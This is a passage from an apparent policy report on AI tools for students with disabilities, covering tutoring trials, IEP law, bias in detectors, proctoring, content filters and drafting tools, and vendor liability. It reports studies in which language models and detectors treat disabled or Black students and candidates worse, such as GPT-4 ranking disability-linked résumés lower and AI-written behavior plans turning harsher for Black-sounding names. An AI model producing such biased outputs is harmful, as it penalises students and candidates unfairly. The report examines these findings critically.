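Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in Sierra Leone built the AI into half of their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher opened and closed each lesson. About 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours. Stronger students gained most. The trial estimated a gain of 0.25 standard deviations for a student with an average starting score and about 0.06 for one who started a standard deviation lower. All of the benefit was in eighth grade, and seventh-graders with the AI did slightly worse than those without it.

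The trial does not show that students with disabilities would gain little. It broke its results down by gender, age, grade, mathematics and reading, but not by disability, and low scores are a poor substitute because a blind student may be the best mathematician in the class. Poor readers gained about as much as better ones, which is mildly encouraging for a student like Tessa, although a partner could have read the screen aloud to them.

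Oreopoulos and Low's trial in Tennessee is the exception because it reports results for special education students. The researchers randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to practice on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. About 27% of the sample had a special education designation. The program raised scores by about 0.04 standard deviations per term, and this effect differed by 0.002 standard deviations between special education students and others.

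That is nearly a tie, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way. Since the average benefit was only 0.04, special education students could have gained nothing, or more than twice as much as their classmates. The special education designation also groups together students with dyslexia, autism, speech impairments and other conditions, whose results might differ.

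The trial also can't show what the AI contributed. Control students had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software, and the gains were about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without a chatbot. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercises where she made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo worked through typed chat, so students with reading or writing disabilities had to read and write to get help with mathematics. Schools would want to know whether this discouraged those students from using it, but the published usage figures combine all students.

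The university results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), compared sections of the same course and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades. Li and colleagues had instructors design their own AI tools, from simulated business clients to tutors that ask questions before giving answers, and exam scores rose. They credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it, because it compared using the instructors' tools with getting them later, not with using tools designed by someone else.

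AI can teach some people well. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on Graduate Record Examination material. But unlike people studying for graduate school, a tired sixth-grader in a remedial class may not know how to ask for help.

Another concern is how well a chatbot tracks what a student knows. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two kinds of software predict a student's next answer from her earlier ones. An older technique that tracks each student's knowledge beat a language model, even after the language model had 198 hours of extra training. The language model made more errors early on, when a tutor has few answers to work from. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone are unlikely to match the gains from earlier tutoring software. The later trials in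 Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities make that look too pessimistic, and a developer can combine the two techniques. It is still sensible to ask a vendor how its tutor tracks what a student can do.

Average results for all students don't show whether a tutor helps students with disabilities. About 15% of American public school students receive special education. If a tutor raised everyone else's scores by 0.30 and did nothing for them, the average gain in a trial with that mix of students would be about 0.26, almost exactly the figure from Sierra Leone. A district that cited such a trial to justify an AI tutor for students with IEPs would be guessing, as would a critic who cited the falling grades at one university to argue that the tutor must harm them.

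### Peer-reviewed research "to the extent practicable"

This evidence matters when a team writes an IEP because IDEA requires the plan to state the special education, related services and supplementary aids the child will get, "based on peer-reviewed research to the extent practicable". Peer-reviewed research is research that other researchers checked before a journal published it. The requirement covers a tool that the team writes into the plan as a service or aid, but not a chatbot that the school gives to everyone and the plan doesn't mention.

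The Education Department explained in 2006 that "to the extent practicable" depends on what peer-reviewed research is available, and that using a service without such research doesn't automatically deny a child FAPE. In *Ridley School District v. M.R.* (2012), parents in Pennsylvania argued that their daughter's reading program wasn't backed by good enough research. The federal appeals court ruled for the district, holding that schools should rely on peer-reviewed research as far as possible but that the IEP team keeps some flexibility. The court left open whether a program badly at odds with the research could deny FAPE.

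Peer-reviewed studies can still be weak. Paglialunga and Melogno searched only for peer-reviewed studies, and none of the 11 they found had a low risk of bias. A vendor could truthfully tell a district that peer-reviewed research supports AI for students with learning disabilities, and the district would learn very little from that. The Tennessee trial is so far a working paper, and the Sierra Leone one is a technical report. Read literally, the rule would accept a flawed journal study of 15 children but exclude a two-year randomized trial. A sensible team would consider both and give the better study more weight.

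The team should also match the research to the outcome it wants. Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis is good evidence for giving Tessa read-aloud software in science, but it is no evidence for using the software to teach her to read long words. For Leo, single-case studies of people who communicate as he does may be the best research available, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" allows the team to use them.

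If the district proposed using an AI tutor in place of one of Tessa's four weekly sessions with her reading specialist, it would have a hard time calling the change research-based. None of the trials above tested that substitution. The Tennessee tutor taught mathematics, and the studies of AI for reading are small and weak, whereas researchers have tested direct teaching of word reading for decades. The duty to consider assistive technology doesn't justify the change either, because that duty is about giving Tessa tools she needs.

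Adding the tutor to Tessa's four sessions would be much less risky. The team could introduce it at different times for three kinds of long word, have the specialist test all three every week with the tutor switched off, and log how many minutes Tessa spends on it. The team should also decide beforehand what result would lead it to stop using the tutor. If Tessa is using the tutor for two minutes a week by November, her word scores won't show whether it works.

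## Discrimination: when errors fall harder on disabled students

A tool's average error rate can hide differences between groups of students, just as a tutor's average gain can. For example, software that wrongly flags about 1 in 70 honest students for cheating may wrongly flag 1 in 100 of those without disabilities and 1 in 25 of those with them.

### Unreliable tools and biased tools

Outside testing, an unreliable tool is one that is often wrong. A biased tool is wrong more often, or more harmfully, for one group than for another. A tool can have either fault without the other. Software that falsely accuses 30% of every group is unreliable but treats the groups equally, while the software above is biased even though it is right about almost everyone.

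Bergmans and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested exam software on 30 computer science students and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, which is good evidence that it was unreliable at catching cheats but doesn't show whether it was biased.

An AI tool can also harm disabled students more than other students when its error rate is the same for both groups. Suppose a detector falsely flags 2% of each group, and the school gives every flagged student a ten-minute meeting to explain. Leo, the ninth-grader who types ten words a minute with his eyes, could say at most 100 words in his own defense.

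Number 21 of the withdrawn examples from the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights describes software that counts electronic hall passes and treats more than three a day as a sign of poor mental well-being. It gives low scores to students with digestive disabilities, among others, and the school makes them miss class to see a counselor. The count is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong because the students' bathroom trips have nothing to do with their mood.

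### A false-flag calculation

Suppose that 1,000 students all wrote their own essays, and that a detector is four times as likely to flag a student with a disability as a student without one. These figures are invented.

| | Students | False-flag rate | Expected false flags | Share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without disabilities | 850 | 1% | 8.5 | 59% |
| With disabilities | 150 | 4% | 6 | 41% |
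| All | 1,000 | 1.45% | 14.5 | 100% |

Students with disabilities make up 15% of the school but receive about 41% of the false flags. A principal who read the cases might not notice a pattern, because most of the wrongly accused students have no disability.

The gap matters more as students submit more essays. If errors were independent, a student without a disability would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag over ten essays, and a student with a disability would have about a 34% chance. The errors probably aren't independent, since a writing style that triggers the detector in October is likely to trigger it again in March. Fewer students would then receive any false flags, but some would receive several, and a teacher could easily take repeated flags as proof.

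### Three legal wrongs

A biased tool is not necessarily illegal. A student harmed by an AI tool could have three kinds of claim under Section 504 and ADA Title II.

| Wrong | What the student must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different treatment | The school treated her worse than similar students because of her disability | Staff run only the essays of students with IEPs through a detector |
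| Denial of meaningful access | A rule or tool that applies to everyone effectively shuts her out of something the school offers | Exam software won't start until it recognizes a face, and it can't recognize hers |
| Failure to make a reasonable modification | The school refused a change she needed that would not fundamentally alter its program | An autistic student asks to answer an accusation in writing, and the school insists on a meeting |

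**Different treatment.** The civil rights office set out a three-step test for race discrimination that is also a useful guide for disability cases. The steps are whether the school treated similar students differently, whether it has a legitimate reason, and whether that reason is the real one. A school that runs everyone's work through the same software will usually pass the first step. A different-treatment claim is much stronger if the software uses a student's disability status as an input or staff use the software selectively.

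The idea of **meaningful access** comes from *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). Tennessee planned to cut the number of hospital days its Medicaid program covered from 20 a year to 14. Among Medicaid patients who used hospitals, 27.4% of those with disabilities needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the others. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Tennessee. It held that Section 504 requires meaningful access to the benefit a program offers, not equal results, and that patients with disabilities could still use the same 14 days as everyone else.

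The plaintiffs in *Choate* lost despite a disparity of about 3.5 to 1, nearly as large as the one in the invented detector example, so a student can't expect to win with a ratio alone. But the Court also explained that Tennessee's limit on hospital days did not depend on any "test, judgment, or trait" that people with disabilities were less likely to meet. Many AI tools do depend on one. For example, software that treats steady eyes as a sign of honesty applies a test that some students fail because of their disability, so it is much easier to challenge than Tennessee's limit.

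The Court assumed, without deciding, that Section 504 covers at least some unintentional harm. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed with each other. The Sixth Circuit held in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019) that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral policy. The Ninth Circuit allowed such claims in *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021), a case about two blind students whose college used software and library resources they couldn't read. A student's chances of succeeding with a disparate impact claim may therefore depend on where she lives.

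**Reasonable modification.** *Choate* drew its limit on modifications from *Southeastern Community College v. Davis* (1979), in which a woman with a severe hearing disability wanted to train as a nurse. She would have needed full-time personal supervision with patients and to be excused from clinical courses, and the Court held that the college did not have to change its program that much. Most changes to how a school uses software are far smaller. For example, a teacher who looks at a student's drafts instead of relying on an AI detector is still teaching and grading the same course.

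A separate Section 504 rule, reprinted by FindLaw, bars schools from using "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, including through contracts. The Education Department removed its equivalent rules on race, color and national origin in July 2026 (Walsh and Sawchuk, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, 2026). It now pursues only intentional discrimination in those categories. State civil rights laws may still cover unintentional effects, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026).

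The change did not affect the disability rules, and DREDF's *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color*, a statement from a disability rights group, points out that the Section 504 and ADA rules on effects still apply. Those rules may not be safe, because the change followed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible. The law review article *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that such efforts and Section 504's unclear wording seriously threaten the law's usefulness. For now, a detector that misjudges both English learners and autistic students could lead to a federal complaint about its effects on the autistic students but not on the English learners.

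### *A.J.T. v. Osseo* and proof of intent

Schools rarely buy software to harm students with disabilities, so it matters a great deal whether a student must prove intent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) removed one obstacle. A. J. T., a Minnesota teenager with severe epilepsy, has so many seizures in the morning that she can't attend school before noon. Her district refused to teach her in the evening, so she got 4.25 hours of instruction a day instead of the usual 6.5.

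She won her IDEA case, then sued under Section 504 and the ADA for an injunction and damages. The lower courts rejected those claims because she had not shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a test they applied to students' claims about educational services but not to other disability claims. The Supreme Court unanimously held that students' claims are subject to the same standards as those other claims.

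Under the standards that most courts use, what a student must prove depends on what she wants:

- To establish a violation or get an injunction, she does not have to prove intent. She could get an order to stop using a tool even if everyone at the school meant well.
- To get compensatory damages, she must prove intentional discrimination. Most appeals courts accept deliberate indifference, which means that the school disregarded a strong likelihood that its action would violate her rights. She doesn't have to show ill will.

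When a school uses an AI tool, whether it was deliberately indifferent will often depend on what it knew and when. Suppose a detector flags an autistic boy's essay in September, and the school, which has no reason to doubt the product, gives him a zero. A court would be unlikely to award damages for that decision. In October his parents bring the principal his dated drafts and a letter from his psychologist about his formal writing style. If the principal files them unread and punishes the boy the next time the detector flags his work, the case for damages is much stronger.

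This gives a district a perverse reason not to test its software, since it can't disregard a risk it doesn't know about. But a court can still issue an injunction against a district that didn't know, and one well-documented complaint can be enough to make the district aware of the risk.

The standards could change, because the Court ruled only that schools don't get a special one. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that he would consider requiring intent for every claim under the two laws. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, replied that a building with stairs excludes a wheelchair user whatever the architect intended. If Thomas's suggestion became law, most claims about biased software would fail. For now, the ruling helps students, and Akins and Nooks (2026) told school boards to expect more disability claims in *Supreme Court Changes the Legal Playing Field for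 Students with Disabilities*.

### Proctoring software that misreads eye movements

In Example 13 of the withdrawn guidance, a university student's vision impairment makes her eyes move in ways that exam software flags as suspicious. Her professor accuses her of cheating, and she fails the exam. She appeals and asks to take future exams without the software. The university doesn't answer her request and threatens to expel her if the software flags her again.

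Different treatment is her weakest claim, because the software applies the same test to every student's eyes. Her claim about meaningful access is much stronger. The university offers students a fair chance to earn a grade, and she doesn't have that chance if she risks expulsion every time she looks at the screen. She doesn't need an audit or an error rate for people with her condition, since she can show how the mistake happens in her own case.

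Her strongest claim is the one about a reasonable modification, which the civil rights office also chose, under the name "academic adjustments". The university could turn off the eye tracking, have a person watch her, or give her the exam in a supervised room. It could choose among these if each worked for her, but it couldn't ignore her. None of these would change what the exam tests. The university threatened to expel her after she had explained the problem, which also helps her claim for damages.

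Her case would be harder if she had told nobody about her impairment until after the exam. A university generally doesn't have to provide an adjustment that nobody has requested. It should still reconsider the cheating charge once it learns about her eyes, because the flag is no longer good evidence that she cheated.

No published study appears to measure how often proctoring software falsely flags students with disabilities. The best evidence of bias concerns skin color. *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined results for 357 university students and found that the software was significantly more likely to mark those with darker skin for review. Women with the darkest skin fared worst. The study didn't measure disability bias, but it makes such bias more plausible by showing that this kind of software can react to people's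 bodies as well as their behavior.

### A content filter and a Section 504 plan

In Example 17, the software works correctly. A middle school uses it to monitor school devices for language that breaks the code of conduct. A boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder has a compulsion to say certain swear words, and his Section 504 plan covers how he is working on the compulsion and what staff should do when he uses the words. He types some of them in a chat with a friend, and the software alerts the school. The principal punishes him immediately, without looking at the plan.

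The boy did type the words, so a more accurate filter would have produced the same alert. The principal also treated him like any other student who swears. That would be a good defense against a claim of different treatment, but it doesn't work here because the plan required the school to treat him differently. The civil rights office would have investigated whether ignoring the plan had denied him FAPE.

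The school could send alerts about him to a counselor who knows the plan, and forbid anyone to punish a student based on an alert alone. Telling the software to ignore his listed words would be simpler, but it would give the vendor information about his disability and might hide a threat. The plan's procedure for swearing wouldn't cover threats, so staff would need to respond to those separately.

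The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the monitoring company Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. This suggests that the software is an unreliable guide to real problems. The figures are not broken down by disability, so they can't show whether the software is biased against disabled students.

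The evidence is more direct for language models that moderate text. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) ran short sentences through a widely used program that scores how "toxic" a comment is, from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A filter built on scores like these could lead a school to discipline a student for mentioning her own disability. The program may have improved since then, but a district can repeat the test on its own filter in an afternoon.

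### Language models and behavior plans

Some of the clearest tests of disability bias in chatbots come from hiring. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank two versions of a résumé for a research job. One version had extra achievements linked to a disability, such as a leadership award and a scholarship. That version should have ranked first every time, but GPT-4 put it first in only about a quarter of 60 trials. When told to avoid ableist bias, GPT-4 ranked it first in 37 of 60, though the improvement was small for some disabilities.

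The problem extends beyond GPT-4. Phutane and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six language models produce 2,820 hiring scenarios and found significantly more harmful content about candidates with disabilities. Neither study tested IEPs. A biased résumé ranking penalizes a candidate for a disability that should be irrelevant, but an IEP has to take the student's disability into account. The comparable mistake in an IEP would be setting a lower goal for a student only because her file mentions autism, when her reading scores match a classmate's.

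Behavior intervention plans, which set out how staff will prevent and respond to a student's difficult behavior, create more chances for harm. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested AI tools for teachers from Google and MagicSchool in 2025. It requested plans for the same behavior 50 times using names common among white Americans and 50 times using names common among Black Americans. The plans for the second set of names were harsher on average, although few looked wrong on their own. Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the result, and Google turned off its shortcut for writing these plans.

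This comparison is stronger than the Georgetown lab's tests of gender in IEPs because each kind of prompt was run many times. It measured racial bias, but it matters here because many students who need behavior plans have disabilities. To test for disability bias, a researcher could keep the behavior and the name the same and change only the diagnosis. Some differences between the plans would be appropriate, because a child who throws a chair when a room is too loud needs a different plan from one who does it to get out of mathematics. Experts would have to judge which differences followed from the facts. No such study appears to have been published.

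### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Two-thirds of American teachers used them regularly, according to a 2024 survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't identify a copied source, so a student has nothing specific to refute.

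The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more native, the average rate fell to 11.6%. These results may not hold for current products.

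False-positive rates now vary widely among detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports rates from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT existed. The rate also depends on how a school reads the results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on old admissions essays. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold if a reader also counted essays it labeled "mixed" and accepted less confident results.

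That tenfold rise suggests a risk for students who use assistive technology. If Tessa dictates an essay and software fixes her grammar, a detector may accurately label the text "mixed" even though her IEP allows her to write this way. A teacher who concluded from that label that she had cheated would be wrong.

None of those three sources gives error rates for writers with disabilities. Chambers and Kelley do, for people who are probably autistic. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. Because the detector flagged short posts more often and the autism posts were shorter, the researchers also compared about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words:

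| | Autism forums | General forums |
|---|---|---|
| Full posts flagged | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 300-word posts flagged | 1.7% | 1.2% |

After adjustment for other features of the text, 300-word posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 81%). The difference is real for this detector but small in absolute terms, at about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

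The study tested only one obsolete detector, on casual posts rather than schoolwork. The researchers inferred autism from the choice of forum, and some recent posts may have been AI-generated. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, because including some autistic writers in the general group would shrink the measured difference. That is possible, but the forums also discuss different topics, so the gap may reflect subject matter rather than how autistic people write.

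Before this study, the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused of sending AI-written emails and blamed the accusation on being autistic, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation. Such stories show that false accusations happen and can be very distressing, but not how often they happen or whether other students face fewer. The explanations people give for the errors may also be wrong. Detectors tend to flag predictable, uniform prose, but the posts from autism forums were about as varied as the others, or slightly more so.

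Teachers sometimes run an essay through a second detector to be safe. When Chambers and Kelley tried another free detector, it gave the same scores as the first, to two decimal places. They suspect that some products are built on OpenAI's model. If so, a second detector may only repeat the first one's result rather than provide an independent check.

### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

The clearest court case about an AI detector and a student with a disability is from New York. Orion Newby, who is autistic, started in 2024 at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, and joined its support program for students with autism and similar conditions. A tutor from the program helped him with a history essay. The detection service Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, his professor gave him a zero, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents ran the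 essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

Newby sued. According to Newsday, he argued that his disabilities and the tutoring had shaped the style of the essay, which the university had considered "too advanced" for a first-year student. He also claimed that Adelphi had used his disability against him (Kovac, 2026, *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*). Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his own experience and the essay's content.

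In January 2026 the Nassau County Supreme Court threw out the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The judge reasoned that the professor had undermined the case against Newby by later emailing him to suggest that he contest the charge. The judge also faulted Adelphi for not letting Newby have an adviser, not considering the results from the other detectors, and letting the official who issued the finding also decide the appeal.

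The judge in *Newby* applied a New York standard under which courts overturn a private university's discipline if it is irrational or breaks the university's own rules. A student without a disability could have won for the same reasons. The judge didn't decide whether Turnitin was accurate, whether it was biased against autistic writers, or whether Adelphi had violated Section 504, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a ruling that AI detectors discriminate.

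Schools do better in court when they have more evidence than an AI detector's score. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to raise the grade of a student it had punished for using AI. Turnitin had flagged his project, but the teacher had also found citations to books that don't exist. The document's revision history showed that he had spent 52 minutes on it, while his classmates had spent seven to nine hours on theirs.

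Even a revision history can mislead in a disability case. If Tessa dictates a 600-word essay in one program and pastes it into another, the second program's history will show all the text appearing at once. Her teacher should ask to see the dictation file, or have her talk through the argument, before treating the paste as evidence of cheating.

### Replies from defenders of AI

Defenders of these tools can reply that people are biased too. DREDF reports that human decision-makers in schools have suspended Black students with disabilities at roughly three times the rate of white students with disabilities. Chambers and Kelley note that humans are no better than software at spotting AI writing, and that one admissions officer's criteria for spotting it closely resembled descriptions of autistic storytelling. A school that drops its detector and relies on teachers' instincts may be no fairer.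 It could instead ask every student for drafts and a short conversation about the work, with adjustments for those who need them.

A tool is also easier to test than a person. A researcher can give a chatbot the same behavior report a thousand times, changing only the diagnosis, which would be impractical with a principal. This advantage depends on someone running the test and on the vendor not changing the model soon afterward.

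Some gaps also close as models improve. The error rates for GPTZero and Pangram are far below 61.3%, although they were measured on different writers. But overall accuracy can improve faster than fairness, as it did in speech recognition for people with dysarthria. Suppose the detector in the earlier calculation improves until it falsely flags 0.1% of students without disabilities and 0.8% of students with them. The expected number of false flags falls from 14.5 to about two, but the share falling on students with disabilities rises from 41% to 59%. The school should still prefer the improved detector, because it harms far fewer students in both groups.

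### Why audits are hard

An audit compares a tool's errors across groups, which is difficult when the groups are small. If a detector falsely flagged 6 of a school's 150 students with disabilities, its underlying false-flag rate for such students could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 8.5%. An auditor would need about 425 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 1% and 4%.

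"Students with disabilities" is also too broad a category for many tools. Eye-tracking software might work perfectly for students with dyslexia and fail for those with involuntary eye movements, and an average over both would look fine. But dividing the group leaves even fewer students in each part. If the detector flagged none of a school's 20 autistic students, the true rate at which it flags such students could still be as high as about 14%. Some students are also hard to categorize because they have more than one disability, hide the ones they have, or have no diagnosis.

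The auditor also has to know which flags are false. Essays from before late 2022 help because students couldn't have used ChatGPT to write them. Under a proper privacy agreement, a district that kept old essays could match them with special education records and use them to test a detector. But those students would have used older assistive technology, so the results might not apply to students who write with today's dictation and grammar tools.

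Districts could pool their data, as with speech screeners, or vendors could pay for independent tests. Either approach could produce useful error rates for students with autism or dyslexia, but not for a deafblind student who may be the only person in her state using a certain exam program. Before her first exam, someone should sit with her while she tries the program and see what it flags.

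## Responsibility: who answers for an AI tool's mistake?

If nobody tests an exam program with a deafblind student beforehand and it locks her out, she can complain about her school. The employee who ignored her request for a trial may face discipline, and the school may seek a refund from the software company. Different rules govern the complaint, the discipline and the refund, but people often treat them as one issue when they ask who is responsible for AI.

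| | Owed to | Source of the duty | If an AI draft drops a student's speech therapy and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | The student and her parents | IDEA, Section 504, the ADA | A hearing officer can order the district to make up the sessions |
| Professional responsibility | Students, the employer, the licensing body | Job duties, licensing rules, ethics codes | The district can discipline a teacher who never read the draft |
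| Contractual responsibility | The other party to the contract | The contract | The vendor may owe the district a refund, or nothing |

### Why the district stays answerable

IDEA puts duties on states and school districts, not on software companies. Its closest rule on outside providers covers private schools. If a district places a child in a private school and that school carries out the IEP, the district and the state must still answer for meeting IDEA's requirements. Since the district keeps its duty even when another school teaches the child all day, it can hardly transfer that duty to a software company, which is much less involved in the child's education.

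If the company behind Leo's communication software shuts down, the district must find him another way to communicate, because he can't speak without it. The district can't ask his parents to wait while it argues with the company about a refund. A short interruption doesn't necessarily deny him FAPE. In *Van Duyn v. Baker School District* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a school violates IDEA when it materially fails to carry out an IEP, which means more than a minor shortfall. A month without a way to speak would meet that standard, though an afternoon's outage probably wouldn't.

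The withdrawn examples from the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights also place responsibility on the school. In Example 4, a district buys facial recognition software without knowing that it often misidentifies Black people. Staff repeatedly stop the wrong students, and the school ignores their complaints. The office would have had reason to investigate, even though the fault began with the product. In Example 12, a girl complains that her basketball team always gets weeknight games and late practices. The athletic director replies that the AI tool is responsible for scheduling and that she doesn't know how to change it. Because she still oversees the schedule, her reply comes close to admitting fault.

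### What a teacher risks

Teachers rarely have to pay personally for a bad plan. IDEA orders are directed at the district, and most courts don't let students sue individual employees under Section 504 or ADA Title II. The usual counterexample is *Doe v. Withers*, a 1993 West Virginia case in which a jury ordered a history teacher to pay $15,000 for refusing to give a student with a learning disability the oral tests required by the student's plan. Later rulings have made such suits harder. The teacher had also refused to follow a plan, which is much worse than missing a sentence that an AI tool invented in a draft.

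For that kind of mistake, a teacher is more likely to get a poor evaluation, a reprimand or, in a serious case, a complaint to the state licensing body. Pasting a child's records into an unapproved chatbot is riskier for her because it breaks a clear rule. School psychologists also have an ethics code. The National Association of School Psychologists expects members to use professional judgment in evaluating the accuracy of computer-assisted findings.

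The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. A teacher could easily end up in this position if her district tells her to use a drafting tool and gives her no time to check the results. She should still answer for what she signs, but so should whoever set her workload.

### What vendor contracts shift

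A warranty is a promise about a product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Standard software terms offer little of either. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users provided ChatGPT "as is" and told users to check its output. They capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also prohibited using output about someone for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact on that person", and gave educational decisions as an example. A teacher with a free account who relied on ChatGPT to decide how many therapy sessions a boy should get would have broken the terms, and she could have recovered at most $100 from OpenAI.

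District contracts usually have better terms, but not on responsibility for a tool's mistakes. AI companies commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but families are unlikely to bring such a claim over a reading goal. The National Data Privacy Agreement, a model contract that many American districts use, makes student data "the property of and under the control of" the district. It covers privacy, so it doesn't guarantee that a recommended goal will suit the child.

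Suppose a district pays $12,000 a year for a drafting tool, and the tool drops speech therapy from 20 plans. If each student misses 30 hours before anyone notices, making up the sessions at $100 an hour costs $60,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the district pays at least $48,000 of that. An uncapped indemnity would help the district's budget only if the vendor could pay. AllHere, which built Los Angeles Unified's chatbot, filed for bankruptcy within six months of the launch.

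A district with bargaining power could ask for promises about how the tool performs:

> The vendor will give the district 30 days' notice of any update that may change scores or recommendations, and will provide error rates for students with disabilities.

Under this invented clause, the vendor would have warned Tessa's school that a software update was about to raise her reading scores. A district with 400 students will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, unless it buys through a state or regional group.

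### Testing the case for human review

Vendors, districts and official guidance mostly rely on the same safeguard, which is that a person checks what the software produces. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A qualified person reviews the draft before the team uses it.
2. She would notice anything wrong, and she could change it.
3. So whatever stays in the plan is her decision, not the software's.

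This works well when the premises are true, as they would be if Tessa's reading specialist had an hour to check a one-page draft. Often the premises are less certain. A teacher who took over 25 students in August knows most of them only from their files. She can compare a draft with the file, but she may not know whether a boy really has trouble with transitions. In an extreme case, number 2 of the withdrawn examples, English learners practice on a computer program. The teachers present can fix login problems but don't know how to teach English as a new language, so nobody in the room can judge whether the program is working.

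Reviewers also need time. If checking a draft against the evaluation and progress data takes 40 minutes, 25 drafts take about 17 hours, or roughly two working days. A district can schedule that time, but a teacher may struggle to find it in April.

Experiments give good reason to doubt that reviewers reliably notice errors. Direct tests with AI-drafted IEPs are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. These figures don't apply directly to IEPs, because a teacher who knows the child has an advantage the radiologists lacked.

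In the closest experiment with school staff, from 1981, Bob Algozzine and James Ysseldyke gave 224 school professionals a simulated case in which the child's test results were all in the normal range. About half still declared the child eligible for special education. They had also been given a referral describing a problem, which may have shaped how they read the scores. An AI draft that opens with a confident list of difficulties could affect their reading in the same way.

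Not every study finds that people defer more to machines than to people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. A teacher may still accept an AI tool's mistake, just as they may accept a colleague's.

Better software can make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality with judging résumés, and those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. The better tool may still be the right choice for a school. Suppose 5% of draft plans contain a serious error and teachers catch 80% of those errors, so 10 bad plans in 1,000 get through. If a new model cuts the error rate to 1% but teachers relax and catch only 30%, 7 in 1,000 get through,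 which is slightly better for the children despite the much weaker review.

### Example 20: a teacher objects and nothing changes

Reviewers also need the power to overrule the software. In Example 20, a district uses past IEPs to train its own program to recommend placements. Black students with disabilities in that district had spent more time in separate settings than other students. The program, which also receives each student's race, recommends separate settings for most Black students and more integrated ones for white students with similar needs. A special education teacher complains, but the principal does nothing because the school lacks the resources to review every IEP.

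A qualified person read the drafts and reported what was wrong with them, but she couldn't stop the school from using them. The district also can't blame a vendor, because it built the program itself.

The principal's point about resources fails with or without software, because IDEA already requires a team to review every child's IEP at least once a year and a group that includes the parents to decide the placement. A school that lacks the resources to review every IEP can't comply with the law. Software can reduce the team's typing, but it can't replace the meeting.

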